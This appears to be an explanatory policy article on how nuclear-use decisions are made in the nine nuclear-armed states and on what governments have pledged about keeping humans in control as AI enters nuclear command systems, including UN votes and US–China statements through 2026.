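# Human control of nuclear-use decisions and crisis communication about AI incidents between nuclear states

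## How a nuclear-use decision is made

A nuclear-use decision is an authorised leader's choice to order, withhold or stop the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Several of their governments have said that humans, not machines, will control that choice. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of artificial intelligence (AI) incidents. An AI incident is harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system, or misuse of one, that is serious enough to concern another government. Both steps are relevant to nuclear-use decisions, which a leader may have to make within minutes, using information that has passed through many machines before a person sees it.

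### Who can give the order

Alex Wellerstein wrote in 2019 that the authority to order nuclear use appears to rest with a single leader in practically every nuclear-armed state (*NC3 decision making individual versus group process*, Nautilus Institute). Lewis and Tertrais (2019) survey all nine states in *The Finger on the Button* and class the United States, Russia and France as "presidential" systems, where one elected person clearly holds the authority. In the "parliamentary" systems of the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan and Israel, they expect several people to share the decision in practice, even where the law names only one. China and North Korea fit neither class.

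| State | Who can order use | Others with a known or likely part | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Defence secretary and chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise, without a veto | Whether the order passes through the defence secretary |
| Russia | President | Defence minister and chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorisation | Whether either of them could block it |
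| United Kingdom | Prime minister | One military and one civilian official authenticate the order | Who the prime minister's secret nuclear deputies are |
| France | President | Head of the president's military staff authenticates; chief of defence staff oversees execution | The emergency line of succession |
| China | Central Military Commission, under its chairman, Xi Jinping | Politburo Standing Committee, perhaps | Whether the commission would really decide together |
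| India | Prime minister, as chair of a Political Council | National security adviser, perhaps as authenticator | The adviser's exact role |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, under the prime minister | Service chiefs | How much weight the officers carry |
| Israel | Prime minister, probably with the defence minister | Chief of the defence staff | Almost everything |
| North Korea | Supreme leader, Kim Jong Un | Senior commanders, perhaps | Almost everything below the leader |

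Pakistan's arrangements have changed since that survey. A 2025 constitutional amendment abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and created the posts of Chief of Defence Forces and Commander of the National Strategic Command. In August 2026, the National Assembly passed two bills to bring the law into line with the amendment. The National Command Authority still has the final say on nuclear use, according to Outlook India's *Asim Munir's Expanding Power In Pakistan*.

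Eight of the nine nuclear states have an official text that names who can authorise nuclear use. The exception is Israel, which does not officially confirm its arsenal. Much less is public about how an order would be transmitted. The United States is the best-documented case because officials have testified to Congress and retired commanders have given interviews. Even so, Lewis and Tertrais found that former US officials contradicted one another about the defence secretary's role. For North Korea, Lewis and Tertrais relied largely on a 2013 law and the leader's speeches.

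### From the first signal to the launch crews

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communication links used to warn of attack, support the decision and transmit the order. US NC3 is made up of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an official estimate of $154 billion for running and modernising them from 2025 through 2034.

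Peter Feaver, a scholar of nuclear command, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. Planners built the US system around the first kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) traces the process step by step, drawing partly on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces.

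The first stage is early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect and assess a possible missile attack. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations process the data and send it to Strategic Command in Nebraska, the joint US–Canadian warning command NORAD in Colorado, and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.

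Duty teams at Strategic Command and NORAD then tell their commanders what they see and how confident they are that it is an attack. The US normally looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar, so that nobody mistakes a fault in one kind of sensor for a missile. But the radars can't detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes into its flight.

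Meanwhile, Kehler says, more senior people join a conference call as the evidence gets stronger, though in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably bring in the president at once. A president could therefore hear of an attack within minutes of launch, based on satellite data alone. The call becomes a formal decision conference once the president wants to discuss nuclear options. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president, and others advise if they are reachable and the president asks, but the president does not need agreement from any of them.

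A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a briefcase with a book of prepared strike plans. After Jimmy Carter complained that the plans were too dense for a quick decision, officials cut them down to a short list. During an attack, the president can choose a plan from the list, do nothing until the missiles land, or ask for a new plan. Strategic Command can draw up a small new strike fairly quickly. A large one would take longer than a crisis allows, in part because lawyers and planning staffs have to review it.

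To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves to the officer at the other end that the speaker is the president, but it does not unlock any weapon. The command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. This can take as little as a minute.

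Launch crews compare the codes in the launch order with codes on sealed cards in their own safes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Two crews' "votes" are enough to launch them, so the missiles could still launch if six of the ten officers refused. The missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives. On a submarine, four people take part, and the missiles are ready to launch after about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

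If the president contacts the military first, the steps are much the same but there is no deadline. Kehler says he would have asked what was happening and why they were having the conversation. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service, in its separate brief on launch authority, expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

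### Why launch on warning shortens the decision

Launch on warning means launching missiles after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads arrive. The deadline is therefore set by the incoming missiles' flight time, which the Congressional Research Service puts at around 30 minutes for long-range missiles from Russian territory and perhaps half that for missiles from submarines near the US coast. Of the 30 minutes, radar confirmation takes about ten, sending the order takes one, and the silo crews need at least two. Any unfinished part of the conference, briefing and identity check must also fit into the remaining 17 or so, and analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. A submarine attack would leave even less time. A president in a hurry might decide before radar confirmation, and so without the second source of evidence.

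The Federation of American Scientists presents the ten-minute figure as the time before the ability to respond at all is at risk. That seems too strong, because an attack mainly threatens the missiles in silos, whose positions are fixed, and the command system itself. Submarines at sea might well survive, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that US policy lets a president "ride out" an attack and retaliate later, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. The ten-minute limit therefore applies only to launching under attack, though Cold War planners built the system for that option. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) points out that they meant to remove obstacles to a fast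 launch and regarded a single decision-maker as an advantage.

Critics want the United States to give up the option of launching under attack. It received several false warnings during the Cold War, and without the option a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president need not use the option, that a president and advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed responses strengthens deterrence. The rules do allow the president to wait, but as long as the option exists, the president must judge within minutes whether waiting would mean losing the country's land-based missiles. Under one compromise, "decide under attack", the president would choose to retaliate at once but order the military to strike at a set later hour. Dumbacher doubts that the military would adopt it, because of its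 effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

### Never without an order, always with one

Nuclear command systems must ensure that weapons never go off without a valid order and are always usable when there is one. Feaver calls the conflict between these aims the "always/never" dilemma, and Lewis and Tertrais use it to explain why states with similar weapons control them differently.

Electronic locks that open only with a code from higher command help prevent unauthorized nuclear use. The two-person rule, under which no one can complete a critical step alone, serves the same purpose, and every nuclear-armed state except North Korea claims to apply it somewhere in its chain of command. In 1948, before such locks existed, President Truman kept the bombs in civilian custody because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

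The "always" side is mostly about surviving a first strike. The United States keeps a flying command post ready to take off within minutes. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the four missile submarines, with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. Russia has Perimetr, a last-resort system that can transmit a launch order by rocket. It can do so only if someone has switched it on, nuclear explosions have occurred on Russian soil, and contact with the leadership has failed. Even then, officers have to act. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version, the "Dead Hand", in the 1980s but never put it into service.

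Ensuring nuclear retaliation can conflict with preventing mistaken use. From 1957 to 1968, standing US orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This guaranteed retaliation but risked war with a country that had not attacked. At a meeting on the orders in October 1968, all of President Johnson's senior advisers present recommended changing them, and he did. The United States withdrew its last formal advance delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons, held by the commander of NORAD, in 1992. Automation raises the same problem because a faster system helps to get an order out in time, but a system error can contribute to an order that nobody should have given.

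### What human control means

A machine has a human in the loop if it cannot complete an action until a person approves it. Meaningful human control also requires that the person have the information, time and authority to reach a different conclusion from the machine.

A US missile crew puts humans in the loop, since no missile leaves its silo until officers turn their keys. But the officers' task is to check that the order is genuine, and they can't tell from the codes whether the attack is real. The president has the authority to disagree with the warning, but perhaps not the time, and has to rely on other people's summaries of sensor data. The control that someone in a given post has can also vary with circumstances. Lewis and Tertrais mention a US submarine captain who indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime, but in the middle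 of a war he might see no reason to ask.

The kind of machine also matters. Rule-based automation follows instructions its designers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert when a heat signal passes a fixed level. A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile", using patterns learned from labelled examples. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can write summaries, answers and recommendations.

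Rule-based systems, classifiers and language models fail in different ways, which affects what a person in the loop can catch. An engineer can trace a false alert from a rule-based system back to the rule that caused it. A classifier may fail on an event unlike any of its training examples and still report high confidence. A language model can write a fluent but mistaken summary, with nothing in the text to alert a hurried reader to the mistake.

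### What a crisis line is for

A leader needs some information that no sensor can provide. Satellites and radar can detect a missile in flight and estimate where it will land. They cannot show whether anyone meant to launch it or, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, whether a missile that can carry either type of warhead is carrying a nuclear or a conventional one. The other government may know both.

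A crisis line, or hotline, is a standing emergency communication link between governments, with agreed endpoints and procedures. One side can use it to ask what is happening, or to volunteer that a launch was an accident before the other has to guess. In a missile alert, the message has to arrive, reach someone with authority and be believed within the same half hour as the rest of the decision. In a slower crisis, governments may have hours or days to check it.

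## What nuclear-armed states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. None of their statements is a treaty. Some cover only the leader's decision, while others also cover the warnings and advice the leader receives beforehand and the steps that carry out the order.

### The three-power paper of 2022

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, these three plus Russia and China. In it, the three governments promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions about using nuclear weapons, and described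 this as long-standing policy.

Informing a decision includes early warning and the advice the leader gets. Executing it includes sending the order and launching the weapons. The clause does not mention making the decision itself, presumably because the drafters assumed a leader would do that. It does not mention AI either, so it applies equally to older kinds of automation.

The scope of the promise depends on the word "critical", which the paper does not define. Computers already process US satellite data before a duty officer sees it, so the United States must think either that this processing is not critical or that people already have enough control over it. Using an AI system to filter the same data might or might not count as critical.

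The three governments also promised to maintain procedures "allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. This is the only pledge that refers to time. They also offered in the paper to help create and improve secure communication links among the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states.

The working paper records the policy of its three Western sponsors and lists ideas that the conference could endorse. In a statement published by the UK government in August 2022, ministers presented the paper as an example of how they would put an earlier declaration into practice. In that declaration, made in January 2022, the leaders of all five NPT nuclear-weapon states agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". By July, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the three sponsors used the working paper to condemn Russia's "reckless nuclear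 actions". Neither Russia nor China sponsored the paper.

Each of the three also has its own national version of the commitment. The texts are in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it uses AI in its strategic systems. France cited the three-power commitment again in its report to the 2026 NPT conference.

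The US promise has changed slightly. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The Trump administration repeated the promise in its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, but added "in all cases" and left out "critical", which makes the promise broader as written.

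But "in the loop" may be a lower standard than "control and involvement". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's 2012 definition, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. What the phrase requires is less clear when a machine gives advice. Someone who has to press "approve" before a report goes to the president is in the loop, even if they cannot check the report.

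### The clause the United States dropped in 2023

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on military AI, the US State Department announced a declaration that it hoped other governments would support. One of its guidelines was the nuclear clause from the three-power paper. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* describes the clause as a key proposal, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists it second, after a guideline on legal reviews. The only real change was from "we will maintain" to "States should maintain", which turned a promise by three governments about their own weapons into a proposed standard for all states.

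The version that governments endorsed that November has no nuclear clause. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the full text, which is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, comment on all ten of the declaration's guidelines but do not mention the missing nuclear clause. Steene was a Pentagon official who had worked on the declaration.

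The United States may have wanted as many signatures as possible for its general rules and decided to pursue the nuclear question separately. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* fits that explanation, as it includes a report that Washington had also asked other nations to agree that humans remain in control of nuclear weapons. If wide support was the aim, the declaration did well. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reports 32 endorsements on 1 November and 47 soon afterwards.

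Some of what remains in the declaration is relevant to nuclear command. It says senior officials should oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications". States should test systems rigorously and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. They should also train the people who use these systems or approve their use, to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Steene and Jenks stress that none of this is legally binding.

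The nuclear clause reappeared the following year in the "Blueprint for Action" from a second summit on military AI, held in South Korea. This time the text called human control and involvement "especially crucial". The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the endorsers.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

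Each government published its own account rather than a joint document, and the two differ slightly. The American account adds a sentence on developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), does not include that sentence, and its English version describes the presidents as "stressing" the need for human control, while the White House describes them as "affirming" it.

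Neither difference seems to matter much. A few hours later the ministry published a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which its spokesperson used "affirmed" and included the point about military AI. The Chinese-language readout, as it appears in Nanhai Today's *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤* (2024), uses 确认, which means "confirm" or "affirm", so "stressed" was probably a translator's choice.

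The nuclear line comes at the very end of the main body of the Chinese readout. Earlier reports had suggested that the United States was pressing a reluctant China to agree, and a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests the placement may reflect that reluctance. This is thin evidence, because the ministry's spokesperson repeated the line the same day in a list of "common understandings". Sullivan, on the American side, gave better evidence of the statement's limits when he called it a starting point, an agreement on basic principles that would need a lot of further work through military channels.

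Nobody had laid out what that work would be. *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, an Asia Financial report based partly on Reuters, said it was unclear whether talks or action would follow. American and Chinese officials had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but apparently did not discuss nuclear decisions.

The Lima wording is narrower than the three-power paper's. It covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and leaves out the information that leads up to the decision and the actions that follow from it. Its advantage is that China agreed to it. It added little to the obligations of the United States, which had already promised more.

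### Russia, China and the states outside the treaty

Russia has made its statements alone. Commenting in December 2024 on a United Nations resolution about military AI, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and said that the human who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. It opposed putting "meaningful human control" and several similar terms into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia went further on nuclear weapons in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, writing that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in that field, under strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. The English wording of both statements comes from the Arms Control Association's unofficial machine translations, so individual words may not be exact.

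Russia's complaint about vague terms also applies to its own pledge, because "decisive role" has no settled meaning. For example, if Perimetr, the last-resort launch system, were used, officers would still have to act, so humans would be involved. But the highest leaders would already be out of contact and could hardly oversee them, unless having switched the system on earlier counts as oversight.

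In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China wrote that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The sentence does not refer specifically to nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement remains China's most specific pledge.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri made India's pledge at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026, saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This is a little broader than the Lima wording, since it also covers decisions about where to deploy nuclear weapons and how ready to keep them.

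In its comment on the UN resolution, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It said that it supports the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan was endorsing other states' promises more than making one about its own command system, although its support for the 2024 blueprint also suggests that it favours human control. In doing so, it endorsed the phrase that Russia wants to keep out of international agreements.

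The Arms Control Association's survey has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Either government may have addressed the question elsewhere, but there is no known pledge from either. Israel could hardly make one without confirming that it has nuclear weapons.

### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after agreeing to set up the AI incident channel. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans. He called AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The fullest quotations are in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

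Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Bessent was well placed to know. According to a Bloomberg report in Mint, he is the lead American official on relations with China and had earlier worked with Vice Premier He Lifeng on an AI dialogue between the two countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes him beside Trump at the start of the Shenzhen meeting. Still, he is one official from one side speaking on television, and the US broadcaster VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks.

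The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. L.A. Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) quotes Xi saying much the same at the White House in September, when he wanted the development of AI to be "always under human control". This principle applies to AI in general, including civilian uses, and a government could accept it without accepting any particular limit on its armed forces.

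Trump said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), which covers the declaration the two leaders issued with Vladimir Putin on the same day. Fox News reported him as saying that both leaders wanted regulations, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. None of these remarks is about who decides on military action.

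If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is broader in scope than the Lima statement because it applies to all major military operations, including conventional ones. This could matter for nuclear risk because a conventional missile strike on radars or command posts might lead the other side to consider using nuclear weapons. It would also mean that a second US administration has agreed with Xi on some form of human role in military decisions.

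In other respects it is weaker. The Lima statement requires human "control", but Bessent spoke only of humans being "involved". A person can be involved in a decision by watching it happen, or by approving it with little knowledge of it. Bessent also did not mention nuclear weapons, although using them would presumably count as a major military action. His looser language does not release either country from the earlier pledges.

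The biggest gap is that the word "major" is vague. A strike on an air base would surely qualify, but shooting down a single drone, a cyberattack on a power grid, or the automatic firing of interceptors at incoming missiles may or may not. Bessent's first version covered "any" military decision and the other two only major ones, so even the basic scope is uncertain. If the rule applies only to *launching* an operation, a commander could approve the start of an attack and let an AI system choose the targets from then on.

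Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding. But he warned that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He noted that China's armed forces have wanted AI so they can make decisions faster than their adversaries. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

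### How far each pledge reaches

The table shows which stages of a nuclear-use decision each wording covers. "Implied" means the wording assumes human control of that stage without stating it.

| Pledge | Form | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Executing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | National strategy | Not mentioned | Yes, as "political control" | Implied |
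| US, British and French paper, July 2022 | Joint working paper | Yes, for critical actions | Implied | Yes, for critical actions |
| US declaration, February 2023 version | Non-binding proposal to all states | Yes, for critical actions | Implied | Yes, for critical actions |
| US declaration, November 2023 version | Non-binding, with 47 early endorsers | No nuclear clause | No nuclear clause | No nuclear clause |
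| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Summit document that states can endorse | Yes, for critical actions | Implied | Yes, for critical actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Separate readouts by the two governments | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Pakistan's comment to the UN | Support for a principle | Not mentioned | Yes, with "meaningful" control | Not mentioned |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | National policy paper, not specific to nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | "Ultimate responsibility" | Yes, as control of weapons systems |
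| Indian statement, February 2026 | Speech at the Conference on Disarmament | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| US report, May 2026 | National report to the NPT conference | Yes, "in all cases" | Implied | Yes, "in all cases" |
| Russian report, 2026 | National report to the NPT conference | Unclear | Yes, as a "decisive role" | Unclear |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | One US official's spoken account | Not mentioned | A human "involved" | No autonomous "major" actions |

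The broadest pledges come from the United States, Britain and France, and from states that endorsed the 2024 blueprint. Neither Russia nor China has made even a political commitment that clearly covers the stage at which decision-makers are informed. Yet a language model or classifier used at that stage could affect a nuclear-use decision without controlling a weapon.

### Three test cases

Suppose a language model combines satellite and radar reports into the attack assessment that a president receives. The three-power wording applies because the assessment is clearly critical to informing the president's decision. If a duty officer compares the draft with the sensor data and can change it, the pledge is kept. If the officer merely passes it on, a human is involved but hardly in control. That might be enough under the US wording of 2026, as long as the system can't send the assessment without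 the officer's approval.

The Biden–Xi statement and India's pledge do not explicitly limit the model in this case, as long as a human makes the decision afterwards. The same is true of Bessent's version, because an assessment is not a military action. Russia's wording does not make clear whether the "decisive role" belongs to the officer who checks the assessment or to the president who acts on it.

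In this case, the general guidelines in the November 2023 declaration are more demanding than the two presidents' statement about nuclear weapons, though no more binding. The declaration has no nuclear clause, but Steene and Jenks count decision-support systems and the merging of intelligence data among the "military AI capabilities" it covers. A state that follows it would have to test the model thoroughly and train the officers who use it to resist automation bias.

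In the second case, the model ranks the strike plans on the president's list, with waiting as one of the options. The ranking informs the decision, so the three-power wording covers it too. But human control is harder for a ranking than for an attack assessment, which an officer can compare with radar data. A ranking depends on predictions about how the enemy will respond and on the weight given to deaths, escalation and the survival of the country's own forces. Nobody could check all that in a few minutes. Officials could choose the weights in peacetime and test the results in exercises, but the three governments have not said whether this would count as human control.

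The Biden–Xi wording allows the ranking, because the president can still choose the lowest-ranked plan or none of them. That becomes doubtful if the system shows only the top-ranked plan, because the president could still refuse it but would not see the alternatives. Bessent's phrase "any military decisions that SI makes" might cover a ranking, if ranking counts as deciding. The president's part in the final choice would then satisfy his wording.

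In the third case, a leader receives an AI recommendation to launch and approves it within a minute. A human has made the decision, so the Biden–Xi statement and the Indian pledge both formally hold. Whether they hold in substance depends on what "control" means. If it means the authority to say no, the leader had it. Meaningful human control is a stricter test, which a minute might be enough to meet at the end of a crisis that the leader has followed for days, with advisers who have already questioned the recommendation. In a surprise attack, the leader would have little to go on except the machine's conclusion.

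Pakistan's statement comes closest to ruling out the surprise-attack version, because it includes the word "meaningful". The three-power paper separately promises "sufficient time", which is hard to reconcile with a one-minute approval. But the United States keeps the option of launching under attack, so it must either regard a very short time as sufficient or accept that the promise would not hold in every attack. Russia's reference to human "judgment" suggests that the leader should do more than assent. China's phrase "ultimate responsibility" does not suggest this, since a leader who approves a launch is responsible for it however little they understood. Bessent's version is the easiest to satisfy, because it requires only that a human take part.

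## Why agreement on the principle has not produced a common rule

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, with the central demand that humans keep control of them. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, although several had already made a similar promise.

### What the General Assembly asked for

Mexico began consulting other governments on a draft resolution in July 2025 and introduced it that October in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Mexico's delegate stressed that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-generated record of the debate.

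In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to voluntarily tell other governments how they apply those policies. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026.

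The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". It covers more than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024 because it extends beyond the leader's decision to the rest of NC3. Its central demand also omits the word "critical", which limits the promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. But unlike that promise, the demand applies to systems rather than actions, so a state could argue that it meets the demand by supervising a system as a whole, even if nobody approves each output.

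In the preamble, the Assembly expresses concern that AI could weaken human oversight, distort the information that decision-makers receive and leave them less time to act. The preamble also quotes the Biden–Xi statement and the French and British version of the 2022 promise, but France and Britain voted against the resolution.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but the committee had scheduled it for 31 October, and delegates were already explaining their votes on 3 November. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons. Argentina and Burundi, which do not, had also voted against the draft in committee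 (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

Russia and India explained their votes in committee. The reasons listed in the table for China, Pakistan and the three Western states come from a summary by Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

| State | Vote on 1 December 2025 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text does not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
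| Russia | Against | Premature without agreed definitions, and mainly a matter for states with nuclear weapons |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Not known |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other NPT nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Abstained | Key concepts lack a shared meaning, and AI might improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text leaves out AI risks beyond NC3 and ignores differences between states' command systems |

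The Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The UN account lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi as the opponents. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so they were apparently willing to let the UN discuss military AI but had difficulty with the nuclear resolution.

The United States objected more broadly. It had supported a similar general resolution in 2024, but in 2025 it warned against "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare reports. Given that objection, it might not have voted for even a better nuclear text.

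Some states without nuclear weapons had doubts too. Japan, a US ally, abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular or say clearly how the work should continue. Egypt, another supporter, regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back".

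It is unclear whether Mexico or anyone else submitted a successor in autumn 2026. In the First Committee on 19 October, India's delegate again said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### The military AI summits and the treaty conference

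Nuclear-armed states have been more willing to endorse the principle at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the 2024 "Blueprint for Action", including its nuclear clause. A year later, the three Western states voted against Mexico's resolution and Pakistan abstained.

The difference in wording may explain some of this. The blueprint used language that the three Western governments had written, whereas Mexico's text made a broader demand and asked for published policies. A summit text also applies only to governments that endorse it, while the General Assembly addresses every state, including those that vote no.

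The summits have not made the clause any firmer. The organisers postponed the third summit, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and it is unclear whether that summit kept the nuclear clause.

The 2026 NPT review conference was another opportunity to agree on a common sentence about human control, since the United States, France and Russia had each written about it in their national reports. But Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that the conference ended in May without consensus, so there was no agreed final document to include one. Because review conferences adopt such documents by consensus, a dispute over one subject can block agreed language on all the others. Even a successful conference would have left out the nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

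Nuclear-armed states also often withhold support from disarmament texts unrelated to AI. According to the Jiji report, the First Committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons in October 2026 with 150 votes in favour. China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. Their votes on Mexico's resolution therefore reflect a long-standing dispute over disarmament as well as their positions on AI.

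### What Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way meeting of American, Chinese and Russian leaders and issued a joint declaration. They reaffirmed, as the five NPT nuclear-weapon states had in 2022, that a nuclear war must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also called for UN reform, promised to increase fuel supplies and defended the immunity of state officials in international courts. Ozimek describes a four-point declaration and mentions nothing in it about AI. The versions published by the three governments differ mainly in the order of the names.

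Hilotin (2026) writes in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, among other issues. He quotes no such pledge and may be describing the talks rather than the declaration. Either way, a promise to cooperate on AI would not settle who controls nuclear decisions.

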